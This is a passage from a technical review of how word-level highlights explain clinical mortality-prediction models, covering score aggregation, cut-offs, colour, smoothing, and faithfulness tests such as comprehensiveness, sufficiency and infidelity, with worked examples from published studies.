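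Some marks in the same patient's notes made medical sense, such as the one on "guaic pos heme", a positive test for blood in the stool. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez thought that the marks on "clots" and on "pt", short for "patient", looked wrong and might be statistical flukes. The mark on "pt" could still be faithful, since a network can respond to a word that has no medical meaning. The patient was also in the training set, so the network had already learnt from these notes and their outcome. Highlights on a new patient's notes may look less sensible.

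The heatmap shows the nurses' notes after the software removed common English words, so the text contains phrases such as "continue keep pt family aware". This shows the reader what the network received, but a clinician in a hurry would probably prefer the original. For *More Text Please!* (2018), Sultanum, Brudno and colleagues interviewed eight physicians and watched five of them at work. Most had between two and ten minutes to prepare for a patient, and they usually started with the most recent documents. Because physicians tend to mistrust summaries that replace the text, the team recommend keeping the original visible and linking every visual element to it.

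### Joining word pieces

ISeeU2 scored whole words, but BERT models score tokens, and many medical words are split into several tokens. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) gives the example of "appendicitis", which BERT splits into "app", "end", "icit" and "is". A vocabulary learnt from medical text keeps more of these words whole. In a sample of such text, *CharacterBERT* (2020) found that about 13% of word occurrences were single tokens in a medical vocabulary but two or more tokens in BERT's general vocabulary.

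If the software doesn't join the pieces of a split word, the reader sees fragments. *A Multimodal Transformer* (2022), which predicts death from notes and measurements, lists the 20 tokens with the highest integrated gradients, including "##hage" and "##tour". The hash signs mean that the piece continues a word. The reader has to guess the whole word, which for "##hage" is probably "hemorrhage".

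A word's score can be the sum, average or maximum of its pieces' scores. If the four pieces of "appendicitis" score +3, −1, +2 and 0, the sum is 4, the average is 1 and the maximum is 3. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum when it compares highlights with words that people marked. The maximum is a poor choice for a mortality display, because a word whose pieces score −5, −4 and 0 would score 0 and lose its colour. The average penalises words that the tokeniser cuts into many pieces. The sum suits Shapley values and integrated gradients best, because it preserves the total change in risk.

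Methods that remove words to score them should join word pieces before scoring, so that each word is removed whole. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) describes a tokeniser that splits "saddle" into "sad" and "dle". If the software hides only "dle", the model receives the word "sad" instead, and the resulting scores are unstable.

### Choosing a cut-off

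Almost every word gets a score slightly above or below zero, so a display without a cut-off would colour nearly the whole note. One common rule is to mark a fixed number of the highest-scoring words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, point out that this can exclude a word that scored almost as high as the last one marked, or include weak words just to reach the number. A fixed score threshold works badly because individual scores tend to shrink as the text gets longer, so a threshold that marks ten words in a short note might mark none in a long one.

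Kamp and colleagues let the scores determine how many words to mark. Their rule marks a word if it scores higher than both of its neighbours and higher than the average for the text. They tried it on pairs of short sentences, about 21 tokens per pair, where a model had to decide whether the first sentence supported or contradicted the second. People who marked the important words in these texts chose about four on average. The rule marked 4.5 words with SHAP scores and 7.3 with integrated gradients, so the number of marked words still depended on the attribution method. The rule also made integrated gradients agree better with the other methods than marking a fixed one to four words did, but it was no better than marking a fixed five.

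In a clinical note, a rule that keeps only the peaks could mark "melena" and leave "wo" uncoloured. It also leaves out words that lower the risk. In the toy model from the previous section, the Shapley values for "no", "melena" and "intubated" were −6, +4 and +20, with an average of 6. Only "intubated" exceeds the average and is marked, even though "no" moved the risk more than "melena" did. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), which develops the rule further, notes that earlier versions did not explicitly account for negative scores. A simple remedy for a mortality display is to apply the cut-off to the score's absolute value and use colour to show its sign.

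### Colour and shade

Because red and blue show the direction of a word's effect, the depth of the shade can show its size, but the developer has to choose a scale. If the software adjusts the scale to each note, the word with the largest effect always gets the deepest shade, whether it moved the risk by 20 points or by half a point. A single scale for all notes lets readers compare patients, but a long note may look almost blank because its scores are spread over many words.

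Readers also misjudge shades in systematic ways. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with words in randomly assigned shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. Shade had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and fell in longer sentences. Readers compared shades within a sentence, so the same shade got a lower rating when other words were darker. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade, which suggests that readers mixed in their own opinions of what mattered.

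The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people, and in a third study with 60 people that used real integrated gradients. None of these studies used clinical notes, and clinicians may behave differently. If the effect carries over, abbreviations such as "dnr" and "cmo" would look less important to them than they were to the model.

Schuff and colleagues then replaced the shading with small bars, separate from the text and the same width for every word. This removed the effect of word length, but readers still judged words relative to one another. Bars also take up space, which matters more in a 1,250-word record than in a one-line review.

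### Smoothing

When software colours each word separately, the colours can change abruptly within a sentence. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez found the first ISeeU2 heatmaps inconsistent for this reason, so they smoothed the scores. Each word's new score is a weighted sum of its own score and those of the two words on either side:

$$\tilde{s}_t = 0.1\,s_{t-2} + 0.2\,s_{t-1} + 0.4\,s_t + 0.2\,s_{t+1} + 0.1\,s_{t+2}$$

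If a word scores 10 and the words around it score 0, smoothing changes the scores of that word and the two words on either side to 1, 2, 4, 2, 1. The total is still 10, but four words that had no effect on the prediction are now coloured, and the original word has lost 60% of its score.

Scores with opposite signs cause more trouble. Suppose a note reads "Family called. No melena. Intubated overnight. Afebrile." and the four extra words have no effect on the toy model.

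| | Family | called | No | melena | Intubated | overnight | Afebrile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 0 | −6 | +4 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| After smoothing | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +4.4 | +8.2 | +4.4 | +2.0 |

The filter turns "no" from blue to a very pale red, even though the word lowered the predicted risk. It also gives "overnight", which had no effect on the prediction, the same colour as "melena". The filter runs across sentence boundaries too, because ISeeU2's basic text processing doesn't detect them.

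Smoothing gives the reader a single red passage around "intubated", which is easier to find in a long record than scattered coloured words. It also fades weak, isolated scores, many of which Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez suspect are noise. There is some basis for smoothing in the network's design, since it looks at five words at a time and its response to a word depends on the neighbours. But Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez chose the filter's weights by hand, and the weights don't reflect anything the network learnt. They considered the smoothed version more intuitive, although they compared the two only by eye.

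The table clearly shows the loss of faithfulness. Pale colours may make it worse than the small numbers suggest, because participants in the study by Schuff and colleagues seemed to treat a very light tint as different in kind from no tint. A cut-off after smoothing would remove the palest tints, but "overnight" would keep its colour. Smoothed colours could still guide the eye if the reader can click on a passage to see the original scores.

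### Phrases, sentences and repeated mentions

Readers also sometimes blend the shades of neighbouring words when they judge importance. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating experiment with 100 crowdworkers and sentences from Wikipedia. When the shades were random, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important, while a dark neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, the blending came from the right-hand neighbour instead and affected only pale words. An effect that varies this much would be hard to correct for in advance. Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should show scores word by word.

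Colouring whole phrases avoids the worst misreadings. "No melena", which has a phrase score of −2, would correctly be pale blue. Finding the phrases is harder in nursing notes, where misspellings and private abbreviations are common.

When whole sentences are highlighted, the choice of how to combine token scores starts to affect which ones stand out. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores in each sentence. If "intubated" scores +20 and every other word scores 0, a two-word sentence containing it averages +10 and a 20-word sentence averages +1. Adding the scores gives +20 in both cases, but it favours long sentences because they have more words to contribute. With either method, a sentence with one word at +10, another at −10 and the rest at 0 scores zero and gets no colour, even though those two words may be the most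 influential in the note.

A summary list beside the note could add up the scores of all mentions of a repeated word, so that a fact in six nursing notes gets credit for all six. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023), which ranks words across many documents, warns that this favours frequent words. If "the" occurs 100 times in a record and has an average stray score of 0.1, its total is 10 points, half as much as "intubated". *A Multimodal Transformer* counts how often a word reaches the top ten of a note, and its list still includes "year", "old" and "with", which it puts in a separate category. In the note itself, the safest choice is to colour each mention by its own score, since "intubated" should not look the same in "was intubated" and "never intubated". In its usual form, LIME can't do this because it gives all mentions of a word a single score.

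### Text the model never read

The ISeeU2 network used only the last 500 words of each patient's notes, which left out about 60% of the text for an average patient. Three-quarters of the patients had notes of at least 724 words. The omitted beginning may have included the reason the patient came to intensive care. Keeping the latest notes is defensible and matches the order in which Sultanum's physicians read. But an ordinary heatmap shows omitted text the same way as text that the network processed but that made no difference to the prediction. Marking omitted text separately, such as with a hatched background, would prevent this confusion.

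Length limits have recently affected hospital software too. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by a tool that used an early version of GPT-4. The tool's input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens. Twenty-seven comments were about technical limits of this kind, including a complaint that the summary covered only two notes. Newer language models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the problem is shrinking for summaries, but it remains for the smaller models that many mortality studies use.

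In ISeeU2, the blank padding in short notes lowered the predicted risk. The research heatmaps print the padding as asterisks, so Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez could see its colour. A page for clinicians would normally leave the padding out, and the visible scores would then no longer add up to the change in predicted risk. For example, the words might sum to +12 points while the padding contributes −8, for an actual change of only +4.

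Highlighting words can't show that the model used a note's length, because length isn't a property of any one word. A display could show this on a separate line next to the note. In ISeeU2, this shortcut could affect only the minority of patients whose notes were short enough to need padding. A direct test would be to delete medically irrelevant sentences from a short note and see whether the predicted risk falls.

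### Reading speed and accuracy

Good highlights can save a lot of time. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers judged whether scientific abstracts described a certain kind of study. When a page contained six long abstracts and 83% of them had useful highlights, the median time per decision fell 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, and accuracy did not change. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only 23% of the workers who saw the task without highlights took it on, compared with 41% of those who saw it with highlights.

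Bad highlights made workers less accurate. When only a third of the abstracts had useful highlights, workers' F1 score on the abstracts with misleading ones was 0.18, compared with 0.72 for workers who saw no highlights. When none of the highlights were useful, the score on abstracts with misleading highlights was 0.33, perhaps because workers learnt to ignore them. Ramírez and colleagues also tested highlights from three algorithms, which were useful for between 18% and 62% of the documents, depending on the algorithm and the task. With all three, the workers' combined answers were worse than without highlights.

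In a smaller experiment, reported in *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024), 12 people read short texts about animals and then answered a question from memory. Accurate highlights on about half of the facts did not make them significantly faster or more accurate, and they felt more rushed. Twelve readers are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The paper also cites an eye-tracking study by Chi and colleagues (2007), in which about half of all fixations fell on highlighted areas, and highlights drew the eye whether or not the highlighted text was important.

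In studies of clinicians reading charts, the highlights have mostly pointed to the answer to a question rather than explained a risk estimate, so the results may not transfer to mortality models. Park, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact on Clinical Task Efficiency*, gave 35 doctors and medical students the records of three fictional patients, each with 20 documents. The participants answered questions with no search tool, with a simple text search or with a search that also highlighted synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings.

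| | Time per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.2 minutes | 83.8% |
| Simple text search | 17.0 minutes | 83.7% |
| Search with related terms | 17.9 minutes | 88.1% |

Both kinds of search saved time, but only the broader one improved accuracy. Its advantage over no search was uncertain (P = 0.08), while its advantage over simple search was clearer (P = 0.02). The participants knew why the software had marked each word because they had typed the search terms themselves, whereas someone reading a risk model's highlights has to work out why each word was marked.

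Highlights can also help readers notice text they would otherwise overlook. In *Development and Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Annotation Tool*, clinicians classified patients' cognitive status with and without the tool. When the two results differed, the tool had often highlighted a sentence recording normal memory and attention that was easy to miss in a manual review.

The largest gains come from a study that combined highlighting with suggested answers. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), three doctors and a medical student extracted facts from patient records. With a language model's answers already filled in and the source text highlighted, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. It is unclear from this study how much of the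 improvement came from the highlights.

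## Testing whether highlights reflect the model

Highlights alone don't show whether the model relied on the highlighted words. Researchers test this by changing the note, running the model again and checking whether the prediction changes as the highlights suggest it should. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis, distinguishes such tests of faithfulness from tests of plausibility and of utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people with their task. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by US Food and Drug Administration staff, makes nearly the same distinctions for medical imaging software and adds a fourth criterion, consistency, which is whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

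### Removing the highlights, or keeping only them

The most widely used removal tests come from a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ERASER*. It combines seven collections of English texts in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the software removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the software keeps only those words:

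$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here $x$ is the whole note, $r$ is the set of highlighted words and $f$ is the probability the model assigns to the outcome it predicted from the whole note. Faithful highlights should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the prediction depended on should weaken it. They should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means that the words do suffice.

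Suppose a model predicts a 0.70 risk of death for a patient (the numbers are invented). Removing the highlighted words lowers the prediction to 0.62, a comprehensiveness of 0.08, and keeping only those words lowers it to 0.30, a sufficiency of 0.40. Both scores are poor. If a unit set its alarm threshold at 0.50, the rest of the note would trigger the alarm without the highlighted words, but those words alone would not. A doctor who checked only the highlighted words would miss most of what triggered the alarm.

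Comprehensiveness can also be low even when the highlights reflect the model, because an unmarked repeat of a marked fact can keep the risk up. Whether a fall of 0.08 is small also depends on how much the risk falls when other words are removed. The highlights clearly beat chance if removing the same number of random words lowers the risk by 0.01, but barely do if it lowers the risk by 0.07. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report scores for random words.

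Testing a display by removing the words it marks needs more care when it marks both words that raise the predicted risk and words that lower it. In the toy model, the note "no melena, intubated" had a risk 18 points above that of an empty note. Removing "intubated" lowers the risk by 20 points, but removing both "intubated" and "no" lowers it by only 8, because "melena" without "no" adds 10. A display that marks both words would therefore score worse than one that marks only "intubated", even though both words influence the prediction. In *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which detects dementia from text, the probability is expected to fall only when the removed tokens had counted towards dementia. For a patient with a predicted risk of 15%, the predicted outcome is survival, so the words to remove are those that lowered the risk.

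The number of words removed also affects the score. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which means removing between 4 and 200 words from a 400-word note. If a mortality display colours 20 words, much of its score would come from removing words it never coloured.

The results for film reviews show why agreement with human marks can't replace a removal test. Agreement is measured by the area under the precision–recall curve.

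| Source of the scores | Match with human marks (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Attention weights agreed best with the passages people had marked, while LIME agreed hardly better than chance. But LIME did best on both removal tests, so a team that chose a method by comparing highlights with doctors' marks could easily pick the less faithful one.

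Results were much weaker on long documents. On reports of medical trials, which averaged 4,761 tokens, comprehensiveness was 0.046 for gradients, 0.006 for LIME and slightly below zero for attention. The model was also poor at that task, so length may not be the only reason. Still, intensive care records can be even longer, and a method that works on film reviews may not find the important words in them.

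### Infidelity and local Lipschitz

Removal tests look only at which words come out on top. Infidelity also checks the size of the scores, by treating them as a forecast of how the prediction will change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared error of that forecast:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

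$I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi$ is the list of scores, and $I^\top \phi$ is the fall in risk that the scores predict for that change. The rest of the formula is the actual fall. An infidelity of zero means that the predicted and actual falls match for every change.

The toy model shows how much depends on the choice of changes.

| Removed from the note | Actual fall in risk | Forecast from leave-one-out scores | Forecast from Shapley values |
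|---|---|---|---|
| no | −12 | −12 | −6 |
| melena | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| intubated | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| all three words | +18 | +6 | +18 |

If the test removes one word at a time, leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have 24. If the test removes the whole note at once, Shapley values have 0 and leave-one-out scores have 144. Yeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the best explanation depends on how the test changes the input. Plain gradients are the best possible explanation for tiny changes, leave-one-out scores for single removals, and Shapley values for a particular random mixture of removals. A method can therefore score best simply because the test defines removal the same way the method does.

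*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points to the same problem in another common check, whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass this check by construction, so passing it doesn't show whether the right words got the credit.

Local Lipschitz measures stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare the scores for an input with the scores for its near neighbours and keep the worst case:

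$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

$B_\epsilon(x)$ contains the inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The numerator is how much the scores differ, and the denominator is how much the inputs differ. A large value means a slight edit can produce very different highlights. No particular value is ideal, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods.

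Highlights can change a lot even when the prediction barely changes. In one of their photographs, a change too small to see moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but clearly altered the highlighted regions. Lago and colleagues found something similar in synthetic mammograms, where heatmaps shifted with radiation dose and image rotation while the model's accuracy stayed stable. In clinical notes, the equivalent would be two nurses describing the same patient in slightly different words and getting different highlights.

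Lago and colleagues call consistency the first step in evaluating an explanation, but it is a weak test. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation with the same scores for every input is perfectly stable, yet such an explanation is useless. Some small edits should change the scores, such as the one-word change from "melena" to "no melena", which a faithful highlight has to reflect. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) similarly objects that existing measures assume a model treats two inputs as similar whenever the inputs are numerically or visually close.

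### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are the highlighting method tested most thoroughly on clinical notes. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) predicted death within one year from all the MIMIC-III notes written before discharge, excluding the discharge summary. Its main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions. Adding attention raised the model's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83. This gain was much larger than the one Lovelace and colleagues saw, but the starting point was low, since plain logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82.

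The model needed attention to predict well, but its attention weights may still be a poor source of highlights. Jain and colleagues first compared them with gradients using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, 0 when they agree no more than chance, and −1 when they disagree on every pair. It averaged 0.33 for one outcome and 0.35 for the other, so attention and gradients ordered about two-thirds of word pairs the same way. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step, τ was 0.76. This fits the view of DeYoung and colleagues that attention explains poorly because the network has already mixed the words' vectors.

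A weak correlation doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can fail too, so they also changed the attention weights directly, without changing the rest of the model. They shuffled the weights among the words of a note 100 times, then searched for the most different set of weights that would keep the output almost the same. In most cases, with every type of network, the prediction hardly changed. For one MIMIC-III note, the output was 0.694 with the original weights and 0.699 with very different ones. The words involved included "respiratory failure" and "tracheostomy", and a doctor would notice if their highlighting appeared or disappeared.

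Jain and colleagues also replaced the learnt attention weights with word weights from the logistic regression. Without any retraining, the mortality model's AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. They conclude that treating attention weights as explanations of predictions from clinical notes is unwarranted.

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) had already made this case for other kinds of text, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to it in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept the finding that attention correlates weakly with other scores, but they object to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learnt together with the rest, so someone who overwrites the weights for one text at a time is no longer studying that model. They also argue that another possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, since attention offers "*an* explanation,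 not *the* explanation".

Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments included two tasks on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, finding patients with diabetes and telling chronic from acute anemia, but not mortality prediction. When they forced the attention to be equal for all words, the F1 score for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learnt weights mattered for that task. On two news datasets, equal weights did almost as well. They set those datasets aside because learnt attention can't explain much about a model that performs almost as well without it.

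They then gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. For diabetes, this network had an F1 score of 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learnt itself and 0.75 with the BiLSTM's. The BiLSTM's attention had evidently picked out useful words.

To test the original argument fairly, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole new models to make the same predictions with different attention, and they succeeded. One diabetes model matched the original's F1 score of 0.775, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a possible 0.69. Attention weights from a more extreme version helped the simple network much less than the original weights did, giving an F1 score of 0.50. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that such weights are not equally good explanations. But the more extreme version's own F1 score had dropped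 to 0.69, and for anemia the altered weights worked as well as the originals.

The reply weakens the argument from altered weights but does less to support attention highlights. Two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, and each model's attention weights could correctly describe how it did so. But the experiments don't show that the words with the most attention are the ones that changed a particular patient's predicted risk. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. For a mortality display, attention weights are a reasonable first guess at which words to look at, but the display should not present them as the reasons for the estimate without further testing.

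### A model whose true reasons are known

All of these tests judge an explanation indirectly, because nobody knows the true reasons behind a neural network's prediction. But logistic regression multiplies each word's value in the note by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so the exact effect of every word is known. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) used this to check SHAP and LIME on the van Aken admission notes.

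For one patient, SHAP's list of the most influential words differed by one word from the true list, which came from the model itself. SHAP's list had "coumadin", a blood thinner, in place of "numbertoken", which stands for any number in the text. LIME's list had only two words in common with the true list: "intubated" and "unrespons", the shortened form of "unresponsive".

SHAP has an advantage here. If the words vary independently, its score for a word in a linear model works out as

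$$\phi_t = w_t\,(x_t - \bar{x}_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the coefficient, $x_t$ is the word's value in this note and $\bar{x}_t$ is its average value. The true effect, $w_t x_t$, differs only in what it compares the note with. Almost every admission note contains numbers, so a typical note is close to the average for "numbertoken", which probably explains why SHAP left it out. The near-perfect match therefore can't tell a hospital how well SHAP would do on a transformer, where words interact. LIME's failure is more worrying, since a linear formula is exactly what it tries to fit. One patient is very little evidence, but Naylor and colleagues saw the same pattern with an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each word and adds them up.

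They also scored the explanations using infidelity on 100 notes and local Lipschitz on 35 notes. A good measure should rank the true effects first.

| Model | Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Local Lipschitz (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | True effects | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.00184 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
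| BigBird | Integrated gradients | 0.034 | 21.5 |
| BigBird | Gradients (saliency) | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The true effects ranked second on infidelity, behind SHAP and barely ahead of LIME, whose list had been mostly wrong. They ranked last of the three on stability, and last on both measures for the boosting machine. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive and ask for better ways to apply the measure to text.

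A mismatch between the scores and the test may be part of the reason. The team added random noise to the numbers that represent each note, including the entries for words that aren't in the note. The true effect of an absent word is zero, so the true effects predict no change from noise in its entry, although the model's output does change. Yeh and colleagues warn that scores for a word's whole effect and scores for the model's sensitivity to small changes measure different things and should be compared separately. Because the test can rank the true effects last, it is a poor basis for choosing between two explanations with similar results.

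The larger gap in the table is between models. BigBird, a transformer for long texts, had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.811 for logistic regression, so it ranked about 25 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients correctly. But its integrated gradients were about 50 times less stable than SHAP scores for the logistic regression, and their infidelity was almost 20 times higher. Naylor and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the simpler model gives slightly worse predictions but much better explanations.

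The ratio of 50 is hard to interpret because the two models represent text with different kinds of numbers, so a unit of distance doesn't mean the same for both. The attribution methods also differ. Naylor and colleagues made the neighbouring notes by giving each word a 10% chance of being replaced with one of the ten words closest to it in vector space. Words that close are often opposites, such as "increased" and "decreased", and a model that reads words in context should respond to such a swap. Some of BigBird's instability may therefore be faithful to the model. The case for logistic regression doesn't depend on the ratio, because a display can show that model's true effects without approximation.

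### Notes unlike anything in training

The main objection to removal tests is that the altered notes are unrealistic. A mortality model is trained on complete notes of several hundred words, but a sufficiency test gives it something like "intubated unresponsive family aware", perhaps with hundreds of blanks in between. The output could be low because the remaining words don't support the prediction, or because the text is so unlike the training notes.

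The ISeeU2 network shows how this could go wrong, because blank padding pushed its predictions towards survival. Deleting any words from a short note would add padding and so tend to lower the predicted risk, even if the words had no effect. Random deletions would have the same side effect, which is another reason to compare highlights with a random baseline. The same objection applies to Ravichandran and colleagues' masking test.

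Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) set out the argument most fully in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They concede that if removing words from a trained model's input lowers the prediction, the removal caused the drop. But they argue that the result is misleading because the model was never trained to handle the altered text, so its output depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers it started from before training. People expect a highlight to reflect what the model learnt from data, not these accidents. As an extreme case, they imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words. If the only word is masked, the prediction depends entirely on a mask token that the model never saw while learning the task.

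Their remedy is to train the model on altered texts too. They add a second copy of each training text that keeps only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random, and give it the same label. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. It also worked better than any replacement for the removed words. A hospital would have to do this before deployment, and couldn't do it with a commercial model it can't retrain.

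An older remedy removes the top-scoring words from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) argues that this no longer tests the deployed model. The new model can also compensate by using other words that carry the same information. If "intubated" is removed from every note, for example, the new model can learn to rely on "ventilator", and "intubated" will look less important than it was to the deployed model.

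More recent work tries to keep the altered input realistic without retraining the model. For images, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the removed area with believable new content instead of a blank. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) had already done the same for text, using a language model to rewrite the important words. The rewritten texts stayed within the range of input the tested models normally receive. Erasing or masking the words instead often produced texts outside that range for Gemma, an instruction-trained model from Google.

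Realistic replacements create a different problem in clinical notes. If the rest of the note describes sedation and ventilator settings, the most natural replacement for "intubated" is a synonym, and the predicted risk won't change. If the rewriting model inserts "breathing room air" instead, the note contradicts itself or describes a healthier patient. The fall in predicted risk then measures the difference between two patients, which may be useful to know but isn't the effect of removing a word.

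*Noiser* (2025) leaves the words in place and adds a limited amount of noise to the vectors that represent them. It assumes that text tolerates changes less well than images do, so even small substitutions can produce input unlike the model's training data. Limited noise avoids drastic edits, but the altered vector for "intubated" still doesn't correspond to anything a nurse could write.

Removal tests can also be unfair between methods. Some versions remove more of a word the higher its score, so a method that gives many words high scores loses more of the text than one that gives only a few words high scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for how much information each method is expected to lose. The corrected curves also show whether a method tends to find a small set of words that is enough for the prediction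 or a wider set that covers most of the evidence. The correction makes comparisons fairer but doesn't make the altered texts more natural.

The most direct answer is to train the model on masked text from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be explainable. It learns by restoring masked words in texts where anything from a few words to all of them are hidden, so a missing word is an ordinary input for it. On general benchmarks, it came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power. Steerling-8B is a general-purpose model, so these results don't show how well a mortality model trained this way would predict.

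Because there are now many competing tests, researchers have begun to evaluate the tests themselves. *F-Fidelity* (2024) corrupts an explanation method's scores by increasing random amounts, producing versions whose correct ranking from most to least faithful is known. Its measure recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. Detecting added randomness is probably easier than distinguishing between two good methods, but a measure that couldn't do it would not be worth using on clinical notes.

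### What a passing score establishes

If a mortality model's training included masked notes, and its highlights score clearly better than random words on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, this is good evidence that its output depends on the highlighted words. The result rules out a display that colours words at random and makes it unlikely that the colours merely reflect what doctors expect to see.

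A standard highlighting method can pass the test and still miss many of the words that mattered. Hase and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients and several search methods, giving each the same computing budget. Only one method, a search that directly looks for the words with the best test score, consistently did better than trying random sets of words and keeping the best. It beat the next best method by up to 17 percentage points on comprehensiveness. High scores can also be misleading. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised scores sharply without changing the predictions or highlights for ordinary texts.

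Scores from different models cannot be compared without adjustment. One model might predict a high risk only if a note contains both "intubated" and "unresponsive", while another needs just one of them. For a note with both words, removing "intubated" eliminates the first model's high-risk prediction but changes nothing in the second, though the highlight is equally correct for both. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with similar toy models that each model has its own lowest and highest possible score, and proposes rescaling scores to those limits, which takes a lot of computation. If a vendor reports higher comprehensiveness than a rival, the difference may therefore come from how the models combine words rather than from better highlights.

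Passing the test also doesn't show that the highlighted words are sound medical reasons for the prediction. A faithful highlight would pass whether it marked "hospice" or a shortcut, such as a hospital's standard phrase for dying patients. Only someone with clinical knowledge can judge the reason, but a faithful highlight at least shows that person which words the model relied on.

Most published scores are averages over hundreds of texts, so a method that scores well can still fail on the one note a doctor is reading. The removal tests can be run on every note because they need only two extra predictions, or a few dozen with a random baseline. In the worked example, the display could print "62% without the highlighted words" beside the 70% risk, so the doctor would know to read the rest of the note.

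## What clinicians say about highlights

To find out whether highlights make sense to clinicians, some researchers have a clinician mark the important passages in a note, then measure how much the model's highlights overlap with them. Others ask clinicians to rate the highlights or choose the kind of explanation they prefer. These measurements can disagree even within one small study. In *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026), seven medical students compared ways of explaining a mortality prediction. Six preferred the same one, but the group rated their trust in it at 3.12 out of 5, barely above the 3.10 they gave another.

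### Measuring overlap

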